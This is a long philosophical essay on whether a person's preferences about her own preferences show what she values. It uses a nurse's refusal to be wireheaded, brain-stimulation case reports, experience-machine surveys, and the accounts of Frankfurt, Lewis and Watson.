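# Preferences about one's own preferences as evidence of what a person values

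## Refusing to be wireheaded, and what the refusal might show

Wireheading means stimulating the brain's reward system directly, instead of through the events that normally trigger it, such as a meal or a visit from a friend. Suppose a surgeon offers it to a nurse named Joan. The electrode would stay in her head for life, the current would never stop, and a clinic would feed her and keep her healthy. Joan believes the surgeon and expects the current to feel better than anything she has known, but she still says, "I do not want to be wireheaded."

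Many people say they would give the same answer, and there is long-standing disagreement about what it shows. Some take it as a sign of what a person really values. If Joan turns down the greatest pleasure on offer, presumably something other than pleasure matters to her. They often add that a person's wishes about her own wishes are an especially good guide to her values, and Joan's refusal seems to express such a wish. Others answer that Joan has only revealed what she believes about her desires, and that such beliefs can be wrong. Joan's sentence has more than one meaning, so it helps to work out what kind of thing she said before taking a side.

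### Preferences, and preferences about preferences

A preference, which philosophers mostly call a desire, is a state that favours one thing over another and tends to move the person towards it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most popular theory is that to desire something is to be ready to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Someone can be ready to act in this sense without acting. She can long to stay in bed, for example, but get up and make breakfast because she also wants to get things done. So Joan could want the current to some degree and still prefer her present life by a wide margin.

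A first-order preference is about actions, experiences or the world, such as a smoker's desire for a cigarette. A second-order preference, sometimes called a meta-preference, is about which preferences to have or act on. The smoker has one if he also wishes he did not want cigarettes. He may well light the cigarette anyway, because the wish does not remove the craving.

The wish not to crave cigarettes is easy to confuse with the wish not to smoke. Imagine that the smoker's wife locks his cigarettes in a cupboard. If he minded only the smoking, because of the cough or the cost, this solves his problem. If he minded the craving, it doesn't help, because he still wants a cigarette and wishes he didn't.

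A person's values are the things that matter to her for their own sake. Most people want money for what it buys, so money is usually not a value in this sense. A father may want his child to do well both for its own sake and because he would lose sleep if the child were doing badly. The dispute is about what makes something matter to a person for its own sake. It might be the strength of her desires, her second-order preferences, or her judgement about what is worth wanting.

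The word "wireheading" also has a wider use. LessWrong's *Wireheading*, a reference page on an online discussion forum, extends the word to any method that produces a good feeling but fails to realise what people value, and gives cocaine, cigarettes and gambling as examples. Calling the electrode "wireheading" in this sense assumes that it would fail to give Joan what she values, which is what her refusal is supposed to help establish. The narrow sense is therefore better for this question.

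### What Joan might mean

Joan may refuse because she wants to see her friends and look after her patients, and she could do neither while lying in a clinic with an electrode in her head. If so, her refusal expresses an ordinary first-order preference about the world, like turning down a well-paid job abroad because her friends live nearby. LessWrong contributors describe the same loss on a larger scale when they imagine a civilisation of wireheads, fed and maintained by robots, with no art, love or scientific discovery.

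Not all preferences are for feelings. Joan may want her friends only for the feelings they give her, in which case the electrode would supply those feelings more efficiently. But a father who buys life insurance wants his children to have money after he dies, when he will feel nothing. The policy also gives him some peace of mind now, but he would not accept a pill for peace of mind instead.

Joan may instead be thinking about the person she would become. After a year of stimulation, she might no longer care about her friends or her patients and might want only that the current stay on. She does not want to become someone with those preferences, so in this case her refusal expresses a second-order preference.

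The electrode would not necessarily have that effect. Sotala (2010), in *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead*, points out that the brain has separate systems for enjoying things and for seeking them. A surgeon could therefore, at least in principle, wirehead someone so that she wanted nothing else, didn't care whether the stimulation continued, or enjoyed every minute of it but wanted it to stop.

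We can use this to separate Joan's two reasons. Suppose the surgeon offers an electrode that leaves her wants alone. She would lie there in bliss, still wanting to see her friends, and never see them. If she refuses this offer too, at least part of her objection is about the world, because the electrode would not change her preferences. Now suppose the surgeon offers to change her wants so that she cares only about the current, but the current would never arrive. Joan would go back to the ward and meet her friends on Sundays out of habit. If this prospect also repels her, she seems to have a preference about her preferences that goes beyond wanting certain events to happen. This second case doesn't fully isolate that preference, because a friendship is arguably worse when one friend has stopped caring, so something in the world would have changed as well.

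Joan's second-order preference may be instrumental, meaning that she has it as a means to something else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, second-order desires typically are. Its example is a man who wants to yell at a drunken reveller under his window, but wants not to act on that desire because he doesn't want rocks thrown at the window. Joan, similarly, may want to go on caring about her friends because otherwise she would neglect them. In that case her second-order preference is real, but it depends on her first-order preference for her friends' company and welfare, so the two are not independent evidence that she values her friends.

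Finally, Joan may be reporting a belief about her own desires. She considers the offer, notices no wish for the current, and says so. A self-report is what a person says about their own desires, as distinct from the desires themselves and the person's beliefs about them. Joan's belief could be false, and her words could fail to match it, for instance if she thinks the surgeon would look down on her for saying yes.

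The more Joan claims about her desires, the more easily she could be wrong. "I have no desire for the current at all" is a risky belief. If desire is a readiness to act, any tendency to reach for the switch makes it false. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes another sense of desire, in which the thought of a thing keeps coming back to a person in a favourable light. Joan could have a desire of that kind, and so be wrong, without ever going near the switch. "I prefer my life to the current" is a safer belief, because it can be true even if she is strongly tempted, as long as her preference for her life is stronger.

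Joan could also be wrong about where her reluctance comes from. The blog post *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences* (2012) describes a negative first reaction to wireheading, like Joan's, but then suggests that perhaps people discount the pleasure of drugs only because drugs tend to make their lives worse overall. If Joan is applying a lesson about heroin to an electrode that has none of heroin's side effects, her refusal is weaker evidence that she values friendship than she thinks. She could still have that wariness even though she accepted the surgeon's assurances.

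Sotala thinks no argument can show that a person is wrong about what she wants, even if she later changes her mind. Suppose Joan refuses the electrode, later tries it, and from then on wants it. According to Sotala, the electrode changed her preferences by altering her brain, which does not show that she was wrong when she said she did not want it. He accepts, though, that people can be wrong about what they will like.

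One commenter on the post objects with the case of a man who refuses to try sushi until a friend talks him into it, and afterwards eats it all the time. It seems natural to say that he was mistaken about not wanting sushi. Another commenter suggests that the man wrongly expected to dislike the taste, whereas someone who turns down wireheading correctly expects to enjoy it immensely. Joan likewise makes no mistake about how the current would feel. But Sotala's argument only compares Joan before and after the operation. It gives no reason to think that she can't be wrong today about what she wants today, which is the error the sceptics have in mind.

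Of these meanings, only the wish not to become someone who wants nothing but the current is strictly a preference about preferences. Joan's preference for seeing her friends is about her friends. Her belief that she doesn't want the current is about a preference, which is probably why people confuse it with a second-order preference. It is still a belief, because it can be true or false, while a wish to keep caring about the same things can only be fulfilled or frustrated.

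Joan may well mean all of this at once. A smoker who says he doesn't want to smoke any more may likewise mean that he wants healthy lungs, wants to be free of the craving, and believes the craving has already gone. He may discover at the next party that the belief was false, but he will still have both wishes.

### Two claims about second-order preferences

People who think second-order preferences tell us about values may be making one of two claims. The stronger, defining claim is that a person's values are certain second-order preferences. The weaker, evidential claim is that second-order preferences make some conclusions about a person's values more probable.

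Sayre-McCord and Smith (2014), in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, describe an influential version of the defining claim before looking for an alternative. In this version, a person values the object of a desire if she wants to have that desire, wants it to lead her to act, and has no objection at a still higher level to wanting this. A smoker who wishes to be rid of his craving therefore does not value cigarettes, however many he smokes. Joan values her friends' company if she desires it and wants that desire to govern what she does.

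Because this is a definition, one counterexample is enough to defeat it. Sayre-McCord and Smith describe an alcoholic who sincerely wants her desire to get drunk not to move her. They argue that the desire may still be a central part of who she is, and that she would be disingenuous to disown it. Their point is about which desires are a person's own, and they grant that higher-order desires may explain which of these she owns willingly. A critic could go further and argue that if drinking determines where the woman goes in the evening and whom she counts as a friend, then perhaps it matters to her for its own sake, whether or not she approves.

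Even if the critic is right about this, the woman's wish not to be moved by drink is still evidence of what she values. It makes it more likely that she cares about something drinking threatens, such as her children or her health, because someone who cared only about drink would have little reason to form the wish. Doctors likewise treat fever as evidence of infection, although a fever is not itself an infection and some infections occur without one.

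The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose 80% of people who value friendship above pleasure would refuse the electrode, and 40% of everyone else would too. A refusal by Joan would then have a likelihood ratio of 2, so it would double the odds that she values friendship above pleasure.

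A critic could defeat the evidential claim in Joan's case only by showing that people refuse equally often whatever they value, which would make the likelihood ratio 1. One alcoholic's case is not enough to establish this, since it would take facts about how people in general come to say such things.

Proving that values are second-order preferences wouldn't settle what Joan values either, because the surgeon has only heard what she said. She may have been talking about her friends or expressing a false belief about herself. Someone still has to ask how probable her words would be if she had the second-order preference, and how probable if she didn't.

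Joan might also change her answer if she thought longer or knew more, and some philosophers tie values to the answer she would give then. Idealisation means replacing what a person wants now with what they would want under better conditions, such as full information. Lewis (2009), in *Dispositional theories of value*, defines a value roughly as whatever people would tend to value under ideal conditions, then asks what sort of attitude valuing is and which conditions count as ideal. The second question matters in Joan's case because it isn't obvious whether full information would have to include knowing what the current feels like.

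A more modest kind of reflection starts from what Joan already thinks. She adjusts her particular judgements and her general principles to each other until they fit, a state called reflective equilibrium. If she refuses the electrode but also holds that nothing matters except how people feel, she has not reached that state, and she will have to give up or qualify the principle, or reconsider the refusal.

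## What electrodes do, and how people answer when offered artificial pleasure

Joan's surgeon promised her a current that would feel better than anything she had known. Doctors have been stimulating patients' reward systems since at least the 1960s, and some patients could switch the current on themselves. What they did and said gives us some idea of whether a surgeon could keep that promise. How other people answer offers like Joan's also matters, because if their answers change with the wording, a refusal may have less to do with their values than it seems.

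### Rats and patients who kept pressing

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would press a lever to get a burst of current from an electrode in their brains. When the electrode was in certain deep parts of the brain, the rats pressed eagerly, in some experiments thousands of times. Olds took these parts to be pleasure centres.

The psychiatrist Robert Heath later let a few human patients stimulate their own brains by pressing a button. The best known, a 24-year-old man called B-19 in Heath's reports, had come for treatment for depression, and Heath was also trying to rid him of his attraction to men. According to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, he pressed the button about 1,500 times in one three-hour session and protested vigorously when it ended. Heath wrote that the current gave B-19 feelings of pleasure, alertness and goodwill.

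Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a second case in 1986. A middle-aged American woman had an electrode in her thalamus, deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain, and she could adjust the current at home. As Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* retells it, she found the stimulation erotic and turned it up almost to full power. Over the next two years she lost interest in her husband and children and often spent whole days using the device. She gave herself an irregular heartbeat several times and developed an open sore on the finger she used to operate it. Her family eventually pressured her to seek help.

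Berridge and Kringelbach (2008), in *Affective Neuroscience of Pleasure*, doubt that either patient felt much pleasure. They note that Heath never quoted B-19 as saying that the current felt nice. The current aroused him without bringing him to orgasm, and it never replaced sex for him. It made him want more sex, and it made him want to press the button again. When doctors stimulated the woman's brain through her electrode in the clinic, she described erotic sensations mixed with anxiety, felt extremely thirsty and drank a great deal.

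The argument is stronger for the woman than for B-19. Her doctors recorded what she felt, and much of it sounds unpleasant. For B-19, Berridge and Kringelbach rely mostly on the absence of a quotation in which he describes pleasure. But Heath did list pleasure among the effects, and he may not have written down everything B-19 said. Berridge and Kringelbach claim only that these famous cases are open to doubt, and they accept that other electrodes may have caused real pleasure.

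### Wanting without liking

Their doubts come from a theory about the two brain systems that Sotala mentioned, one for seeking things and one for enjoying them. Berridge uses "wanting" for a brain process that makes a thing attractive and hard to resist, and "liking" for the brain's pleasure reaction when the person gets it. The two usually go together, but someone scrolling through his phone may feel a strong pull to continue long after he has stopped enjoying it. In the extreme case, a person could want something that he neither likes nor expects to like.

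Berridge puts "wanting" and "liking" in quotation marks because neither process has to be conscious. Wanting in the everyday sense involves having a goal in mind, such as a holiday in Spain, while "wanting" in Berridge's sense may be no more than a pull towards a button within reach.

To test the theory, researchers need a sign of pleasure other than how hard an animal works, so they watch its facial expressions. Rats, monkeys and human babies make similar expressions when they taste something sweet, and quite different ones when they taste something bitter. Researchers count the sweet-taste expressions as a measure of "liking".

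In 1991, Berridge and the psychologist Elliot Valenstein used this measure on rats with electrodes that made them eat voraciously. If the current worked by making food more pleasant, the rats should also have made more of the sweet-taste expressions, but they did not.

Later experiments used drugs. Injecting an opioid into one spot in a rat's nucleus accumbens, a part of the reward system, at least doubles the rat's pleased expressions at a sweet taste. The spot is about a cubic millimetre in size. Stimulating it with dopamine makes rats keener to eat but doesn't change their expressions. This is hard to explain if dopamine simply produces pleasure, as people often suppose.

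*Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (2026) identifies another small brain region where drugs can increase "liking". The review *Neural mechanisms of food preference and reward processing* (2026) also links dopamine more closely to "wanting" than to pleasure, partly because a basic preference for sweet tastes may survive when the brain cannot make dopamine properly.

Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, questions so sharp a division between wanting and liking, calling it an apparent dissociation. In his theory, genes specify certain rewards as goals, and the same specification explains both why an animal works for a reward and what it feels on getting it. He argues that this is an efficient way for goals to evolve, since genes need to specify each one only once. That seems a good reason to expect wanting and liking to agree in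 ordinary life, but it is a weaker reason to expect them to agree when an experimenter injects a drug into one cubic millimetre of the brain or a surgeon runs a current through it.

If the theory is right, a patient may fight to keep the current without enjoying it, so his pressing doesn't prove enjoyment. B-19's case remains uncertain because the best evidence for the theory comes from rats' facial reactions, and nobody measured B-19's.

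### Patients who enjoyed the current

More recent patients provide better evidence of pleasure. In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon implants electrodes that deliver a steady current from a battery under the skin. Doctors use it for Parkinson's disease and, more experimentally, for severe depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). *What's in a "smile?"* (2004) describes a patient with OCD who smiled and felt euphoric when doctors stimulated the area around the nucleus accumbens. *The phenomenology of deep brain stimulation-induced changes in OCD* draws on interviews with 14 patients. One compared the start of stimulation to suddenly being very much in love. Another felt happier and less anxious, but also more indifferent.

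The patient closest to Joan's situation was a 33-year-old German man with obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety. Electrodes in his nucleus accumbens had already relieved his symptoms fairly well. According to Nautilus, he went to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery, and the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried different settings with him there. At each voltage, the man rated his well-being and his anxiety from 1 to 10.

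At one volt his well-being was about 2 and his anxiety 8. At two volts they were 3 and 6. At four volts his well-being reached 10 and his anxiety vanished. He smiled broadly and said it was like being high on drugs. At five volts he called the feeling "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety jumped to 7. The two men settled on three volts, which left his well-being and anxiety roughly normal.

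The next day, before going home, he asked Synofzik to turn the voltage up after all. He said he felt fine but needed to be a little happier in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused. He told the man that permanent rapture might not be healthy, and that he should leave room for his mood to rise and fall so he could experience good events as good. The man gave in and agreed to come back for check-ups.

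Synofzik and two colleagues, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins, discussed the case in a 2012 paper, *How Happy Is Too Happy?* They saw nothing wrong in principle with using stimulation to make people happier, even healthy people. They objected on practical grounds, because there was little evidence that it would benefit anyone, it carried a risk of serious harm, and it was expensive. They also argued that a doctor has no duty to go beyond the established therapeutic level because a patient asks, just as patients do not choose the settings of a pacemaker. Nautilus answers that few people know how to regulate a heartbeat, whereas everyone is an expert on their own mood.

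The man soon stopped coming to his check-ups. Nautilus suggests that he was not persuaded and may have found a more willing doctor, but this is a guess, and the magazine reports nothing he said about the refusal afterwards. So we don't know whether, a month later, he still wanted what he had wanted on the day he left hospital.

His request is good evidence that he had enjoyed the stronger current. He had rated it at the top of the scale, and he was back down to three volts when he asked for more, so he was remembering the euphoria rather than feeling it. But he wanted to go home and live his life in a better mood, which is not what Joan's surgeon was offering. Joan might well agree to what he wanted, since she would keep her friends and her patients.

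Other patients have felt much the same. In *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, seven of the 18 patients interviewed had felt elated for about two days after a change in their stimulation settings, usually an increase in voltage. Most of them enjoyed the elation and wished it had lasted longer, although two also found it a bit too much.

Doctors disagree about where this would lead. Helen Mayberg, who pioneered the treatment for depression, told Nautilus that anyone who stimulates the reward system will end up with patients demanding more and more current. Schlaepfer replied that he had never seen even mild mania when stimulating patients' medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibres in that system. At worst, when the current was too high, they felt a tingling, as if they had drunk too much coffee. The location of the electrode may explain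 part of the disagreement. *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders* (2025) links euphoria and mild mania particularly to stimulation of the nucleus accumbens and a nearby bundle of fibres, and describes them as usually temporary. It also lists compulsive shopping and gambling among the side effects of stimulating the reward system, which looks more like extra "wanting" than extra pleasure.

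All these people were ill, and some of what they enjoyed was probably relief. Mayberg's first patient, a former nurse with severe depression, felt a sudden calm when the current came on and compared it to seeing the first shoots of spring. The feeling disappeared as soon as the current stopped. Mayberg sees the treatment as removing something that bothered the patient. Joan is healthy, so there may be less for an electrode to remove. The surgeon's promise to her goes well beyond anything in these cases, although the German man's ten out of ten makes the promise hard to dismiss as impossible.

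### Nozick's machine and Joan's electrode

The surveys are about a different device, the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary experience machine, which could give people any experience they wanted. Neuropsychologists would stimulate your brain so that you thought and felt you were writing a great novel or making a friend, while you were really floating in a tank. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and concluded that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside.

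An electrode changes how Joan feels, while the machine also changes what she believes. With the electrode, she would lie in the clinic in bliss and could know where she was. In the machine, she would believe she was on the ward in the morning and having dinner with friends in the evening. The essayist Brian Tomasik draws a similar line between faking a reward signal and faking a belief. Tomasik (2014) thinks people would refuse the machine because it would satisfy only their wish for their own happiness. They also want their children to be looked after, for example, and they couldn't do that from inside the machine.

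Joan may refuse the electrode only because it does not supply the experience of friendship. The machine does supply that experience, so if she understands the offer and still refuses, she seems to want the friends themselves.

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave Nozick's version of the thought experiment to 79 first-year students of marketing and philosophy. Sixty-six of them (84%) preferred to live in reality. That is close to what Nozick expected, but the students may have had reasons other than valuing reality, such as fear that the machine would break down or dislike of leaving the life they knew.

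### Starting inside the machine

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested that last possibility by reversing the story. In his version, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man comes to your door and explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program. He apologises and asks whether you would like to be unplugged.

If people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality, most of them should also choose to leave it if they learned they were already inside. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, asked 72 American undergraduates, in three groups of 24, whether they would leave. In the group told nothing about their life outside, 13 chose to leave. In the group told that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, 12 did. In the group told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, only 3 did.

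The prison result is weak evidence of how much people value reality, because a person can care about living in the real world and still not want to live in a cell. The group that heard nothing is more informative. The machine offered them only the life they already had, and 46% still chose to stay in the machine. In Weijers's survey, only 16% chose to enter a machine that promised far better experiences than ordinary life.

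De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, which Weijers defines as "an inappropriate preference for things to remain the same". People outside the machine want to stay outside, and many people inside it want to stay inside. De Brigard concludes that we should not treat the usual reaction to Nozick's story as evidence that people value contact with reality. He still defends this view, and in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) he adds that people may also refuse because they dislike taking risks.

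De Brigard's results don't fully support his conclusion. Slightly more than half of the first group chose to give up the only life they had known for one they had been told nothing about. Caution would have kept them where they were, so they had some other reason to leave. A wish to live in the real world is an obvious candidate, though curiosity is another. The groups were also very small. If 13 out of 24 people choose to leave, the share in the wider population could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 72%. De Brigard also never gave his own students Nozick's original story, so the comparison with the 16% is between different students in different surveys.

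The word "inappropriate" raises another problem. Suppose the man in sunglasses comes to Joan's door. The people she knows as her friends are part of the program, and she will lose them if she leaves. She may stay because she loves them, or at least loves the people she takes them to be. It would be odd to call that a bias. Basil Smith raised a similar objection in 2011, arguing that De Brigard's stories and Nozick's treat relationships differently. He also tested his own version on a more varied group in two countries, stressing that anyone who left would have to start life anew, and 71% chose to stay. In De Brigard's study, 59% of students chose to stay when told that life outside was not at all like the life they had experienced.

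### Boris, and the friends left outside

Weijers tried to eliminate the influence of people's preference for the familiar. He asked students to advise a stranger named Boris, who has just learned that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine without noticing the switch. Nearly all his best experiences came from the machine. He must now choose one or the other for the rest of his life. Neither option is the status quo for Boris, and his decision doesn't affect the students' own lives.

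About 55% of 77 students said that Boris should choose the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, compares this with the 16% who would plug into Nozick's original, a gap of almost 40 percentage points. Weijers estimated the sources of the gap by comparing versions that lay between the two. Removing the status quo accounted for about 12 points, and choosing for a stranger instead of oneself accounted for another 12. The largest share, about 16 points, came from changing other features of Nozick's story that Weijers considered irrelevant.

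The status quo therefore matters, but on these figures it explains less than a third of the difference. The effect of choosing for a stranger is harder to interpret. Weijers hoped it would help people judge without bias, and perhaps it does. But a student who would hate to lose her own friends may not think about Boris's, and her answer would then leave out something she values as well as her biases.

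Some of the students' reasons did not fit the story. Weijers found a few that made sense only if life in the machine would feel predictable, although it would seem full of surprises. He also accepts that the reasons people write down may not be the ones that moved them. Even so, about 45% chose reality for Boris when it was familiar to him and clearly less enjoyable, which is difficult to attribute entirely to fear of change. Weijers concludes that the Boris version gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter to how well a life goes.

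Weijers (2018) later looked at relationships directly in *Experience Machine Experiments*. He asked 140 American adults, recruited online, to imagine being offered a permanent place in a machine that would always work perfectly. They would forget they were in it, and they would meet no real people there, only enhanced versions of the people they loved. When asked what would be best for themselves, ignoring the effects on their families and society, 42% said they should accept.

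A second group of 101 people read the same story, except that all their family and friends had already moved into machines of their own and would be out of contact in either world. This time 68% said they should accept, and resistance to the machine fell by nearly half.

Like Joan, many people in both groups seem to have cared mainly about contact with particular people, though a philosopher might describe them as deciding whether to stay in contact with reality. The 32% who stayed out even after everyone they loved had gone are better evidence that some people value reality for its own sake. But they may also have stayed out because it was familiar, or because they didn't trust the machine despite being told it worked perfectly.

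Weijers also found that people who were interested in virtual reality, or who had felt depressed during the past week, were more likely to accept the first offer. He tested many characteristics without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some of these links may be due to chance. The link with depression would make sense, though, because someone who is miserable has less to lose by leaving. Her answer may reflect her present life more than the value she places on reality.

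### The claim that most of humanity opposes wireheading

The surveys give very different results depending on the question asked. They are the nearest thing to a test of whether most of humanity opposes wireheading, a premise people sometimes argue from.

| Situation | Who answered | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original offer | 79 students (Weijers) | 16% |
| A permanent place, judged by what is best for oneself | 140 American adults (Weijers) | 42% |
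| Already inside, nothing known about life outside | 24 students (De Brigard) | 46% |
| Already inside, a rich artist outside | 24 students (De Brigard) | 50% |
| Advice to Boris, who has lived half his life in each | 77 students (Rowland, reporting Weijers) | 55% |
| A permanent place, family and friends in their own machines | 101 American adults (Weijers) | 68% |
| Already inside, a prisoner outside | 24 students (De Brigard) | 88% |

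Only Nozick's original offer produces a large majority against the machine. Among the 140 American adults the majority was 58%, with a margin of error of about eight points. That figure is not the share who would refuse, because a mother could believe that the machine would be best for her and still turn it down because her children need her. Smith doubts that any survey can settle what people would do, since respondents cannot fully enter the state of mind of someone who really faces the choice. Weijers disagrees, but his results at least show how much the details matter.

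The sample is also unrepresentative. Most respondents were students or Americans who answer surveys online, and farmers in India or pensioners in Japan might answer differently.

More importantly, none of the questions in the table was about an electrode. Someone might accept Nozick's machine because she would seem to write a novel, but see no point in an electrode that made her feel wonderful about nothing. Another person might refuse the machine because it would deceive her, an objection that doesn't apply to an electrode that leaves her beliefs alone. I expect the first reaction to be more common, which would make Joan's refusal more typical than the table suggests, but I have no figures here to confirm it.

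A better test would put Joan's own question to people and then reverse it, as De Brigard did. Suppose the surgeon tells her that an electrode implanted in childhood has produced most of her happiness while she went about her work and saw her friends, and he offers to remove it. Keeping it would not contradict her refusal, because this electrode never took her away from anyone. To test whether familiarity explains her answer, he would have to tell her that she has been in the clinic all along.

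## Whether to value something is to want to want it

Suppose Joan keeps refusing however the surgeon words his offer, and then adds that she doesn't want to become a woman who would accept. Anyone who thinks that to value something is to want to want it will find her remark more important than her refusal, because it is about which wants she wants to have. If that view is right, De Brigard and Weijers should have asked their students what they would want to prefer instead of what they would choose.

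Much of the claim's appeal comes from a common experience. A man can spend a whole evening at a slot machine, doing what he most wants to do, and go home disgusted with himself. It seems wrong to call gambling one of his values, and the reason seems to be that he wishes he didn't want to gamble.

### Frankfurt's three addicts

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the idea its best-known form in a 1971 essay, "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", which Watson (1982) reprinted in the anthology *Free Will*. Frankfurt wanted to explain what makes someone a person and what it is for a person's will to be free. By someone's "will" he means the desire that moves them to act. If a woman longs to stay in bed but gets up anyway, her longing is not her will.

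A doctor who treats drug addicts might want to feel their craving so that he can understand them better. This is a second-order desire, a desire to have a desire, but he wants not to act on it and might lock the drug away before the craving comes. A student, by contrast, might want to act on his desire to work rather than his desire to go drinking. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, meaning a wish that a particular desire should be the one that moves him to act. The student can have it only if he already wants to work to some extent, since otherwise he would have no such desire to act on.

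The doctor is a counterexample to the simplest version of the claim that to value something is to want to want it, because he wants to want the drug but doesn't value it at all. A defender of that claim must therefore say that values are second-order volitions, or add some other condition that excludes him.

Frankfurt then describes two addicts with the same irresistible craving. One hates it and tries everything he can think of to beat it. He wants the drug, he also wants to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win. According to Frankfurt, the addict makes that desire more truly his own by taking its side, and he withdraws from the craving. This is why he can sensibly say that he takes the drug against his will, although in a literal sense he wants to take it.

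The other addict has no attitude to his craving. He may plan carefully how to get the drug, and he may have some desire to abstain, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on. Frankfurt calls him a wanton. Animals and very young children are wantons too, and perhaps some adults.

Later in the essay Frankfurt adds a third man, who is delighted to be an addict. If his craving began to fade, he would do what he could to renew it. He couldn't stop even if he wished to, so his will isn't free. Frankfurt still holds that the man takes the drug of his own free will, because he wants to be moved by the desire that moves him.

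If to value something is to want to want it, then the man who hates his craving does not value the drug, and the man who delights in it does. The wanton values nothing, because he has no second-order volitions. This is hard to accept for other wantons, such as young children. A three-year-old whose dog dies may cry for days. She presumably has no preferences about her preferences, but the dog mattered to her for its own sake.

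Frankfurt does not claim that second-order volitions are values. In a footnote he says that a person may form them capriciously and irresponsibly, and that they express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences. He also thinks that people can be as conflicted and self-deceived about their second-order desires as about any others. Anyone who turns his account of the will into an account of values has to explain why a capricious wish about one's desires should determine what a person values.

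### Lewis's test

"Preferences among Preferences", a 1974 paper by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, treats the subject as one of ranking. A smoker at a party may rank smoking above abstaining, and also rank preferring to abstain above preferring to smoke. He isn't contradicting himself, because the first ranking compares two actions and the second compares two states of mind. Thinking in rankings is useful for people who are torn, since someone can rank a desire second and still feel it strongly.

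Lewis defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He takes valuing a thing to be wanting to want it, and the ideal conditions to be the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. Someone with this acquaintance can vividly picture what the thing would be like, which takes more than knowing facts about it.

The theory separates two questions about Joan. What she values today depends on what she wants to want today. Whether the current is a value for her depends on what she would want to want if she could imagine it fully. Lewis stresses that on his theory people's opinions about value are not automatically true, so Joan could value the wrong things by the standard of her own dispositions. (His definition is about what "we" would value, and he treats it as a further question who "we" are. For Joan's values it makes sense to count only Joan.)

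To apply the test, we first have to decide whether Joan is supposed to imagine the feeling the current produces or a whole life in the clinic, which is what the surgeon is offering. She might be glad to want the feeling if she could have it on a free Sunday afternoon, but horrified at the thought of wanting the life.

Next Joan has to imagine that life accurately. She can picture the bed and the empty visitor's chair fairly well, but not the bliss, because she has never felt anything like it. A short trial would help, since the German patient could still remember his four volts the next day. But he also asked for more. If Joan comes out of a trial wanting to want the current, she may have learned how good it is, or the current may have given her both a new craving and the wish to have it. If she refuses without a trial, perhaps she has only failed to imagine the bliss.

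Suppose we could solve that problem, so that Joan pictures the life in full and feels drawn to it. The test implies that she values the life if she is glad to be drawn to it, but not if she wishes she weren't.

But she might also have a reason like the doctor's. Suppose the surgeon is going to operate whatever she decides, and Joan thinks she will suffer less in the clinic if she wants to be there. She then wants to want the current, but it would be absurd to conclude that she values it. To exclude this case, we could require that she want the desire because she thinks its object is worth wanting. That condition seems right, but it means that her judgement about the object mostly determines whether she values it, and the second-order desire begins to look unnecessary.

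Joan may also want to want both her friends and the bliss. Both would then count as values under the test, and she still wouldn't know which to give up. She could try ranking them in Jeffrey's way, by asking whether she would rather prefer her friends to the bliss or the reverse. But she would have to picture both equally vividly while doing so, which raises the problem with the trial again. If she means what she says, the test clearly shows what she values now, but not what she would value if she knew what the current was like.

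### Why the higher desire should win

Even if it is clear what a person wants to want, we can still ask why that preference should have authority over his other desires. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objects that a second-order volition is only another desire. An addict who hates his craving has a desire to take the drug and a desire to abstain, and Frankfurt adds a desire that the desire to abstain should win. According to Watson, this only adds another competing desire, and nothing about it shows that it represents the man's own view.

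A person might not even care about his second-order volition. A woman who watches soap operas every evening might notice in herself a faint wish, left over from school, to be moved by a love of serious novels instead, and find the wish rather silly. It is a second-order volition, at least if she has some desire to read serious novels, but she is as indifferent to it as the wanton is to his craving. Few people would say that the wish reveals her values.

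Saying that the addict also wants to have his second-order volition doesn't settle whether he cares about it, because this further want is a third-order desire, and we can ask whether he cares about that. The same question arises at every level, so the series never reaches a desire whose authority is secure. Frankfurt anticipated this problem, writing that nothing except common sense and "a saving fatigue" stops a person from refusing to identify with any desire until he has formed a higher-order one.

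Donald Bruckner argues more directly that second-order preferences do not trump first-order ones. The smoker at the party shows why someone might agree. His wish to lose his craving gives him a good reason to buy nicotine patches, because they might get rid of it. The wish gives him less reason to refuse the cigarette his friend is offering. If one more cigarette would leave the craving unchanged, refusing it does nothing to fulfil the wish. He may have other good reasons to refuse, such as his cough, but those come from first-order preferences about his health.

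This argument works for a smoker's wish not to have a craving. It works less well for his wish that the craving not move him to act, since he frustrates that wish every time he smokes. This second wish, a second-order volition, does bear on whether he smokes the cigarette in front of him. But it still needs some basis for taking priority over his desire to smoke, which Watson says it lacks.

### Frankfurt's replies

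Frankfurt's first answer, in the 1971 essay, is that a person can end the series by committing himself decisively. For example, a person may want, without reservation, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. If we ask whether he also wants to want this, he can say that the question doesn't arise, because his commitment, in Frankfurt's phrase, "resounds" through all the higher levels.

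Watson calls this arbitrary, because it seems to mean only that the man refuses to consider further questions. He adds that if decisive commitment gives a desire its authority, the levels of desire no longer matter. People can commit themselves directly to a course of action, such as finishing a thesis, without first forming a desire about a desire.

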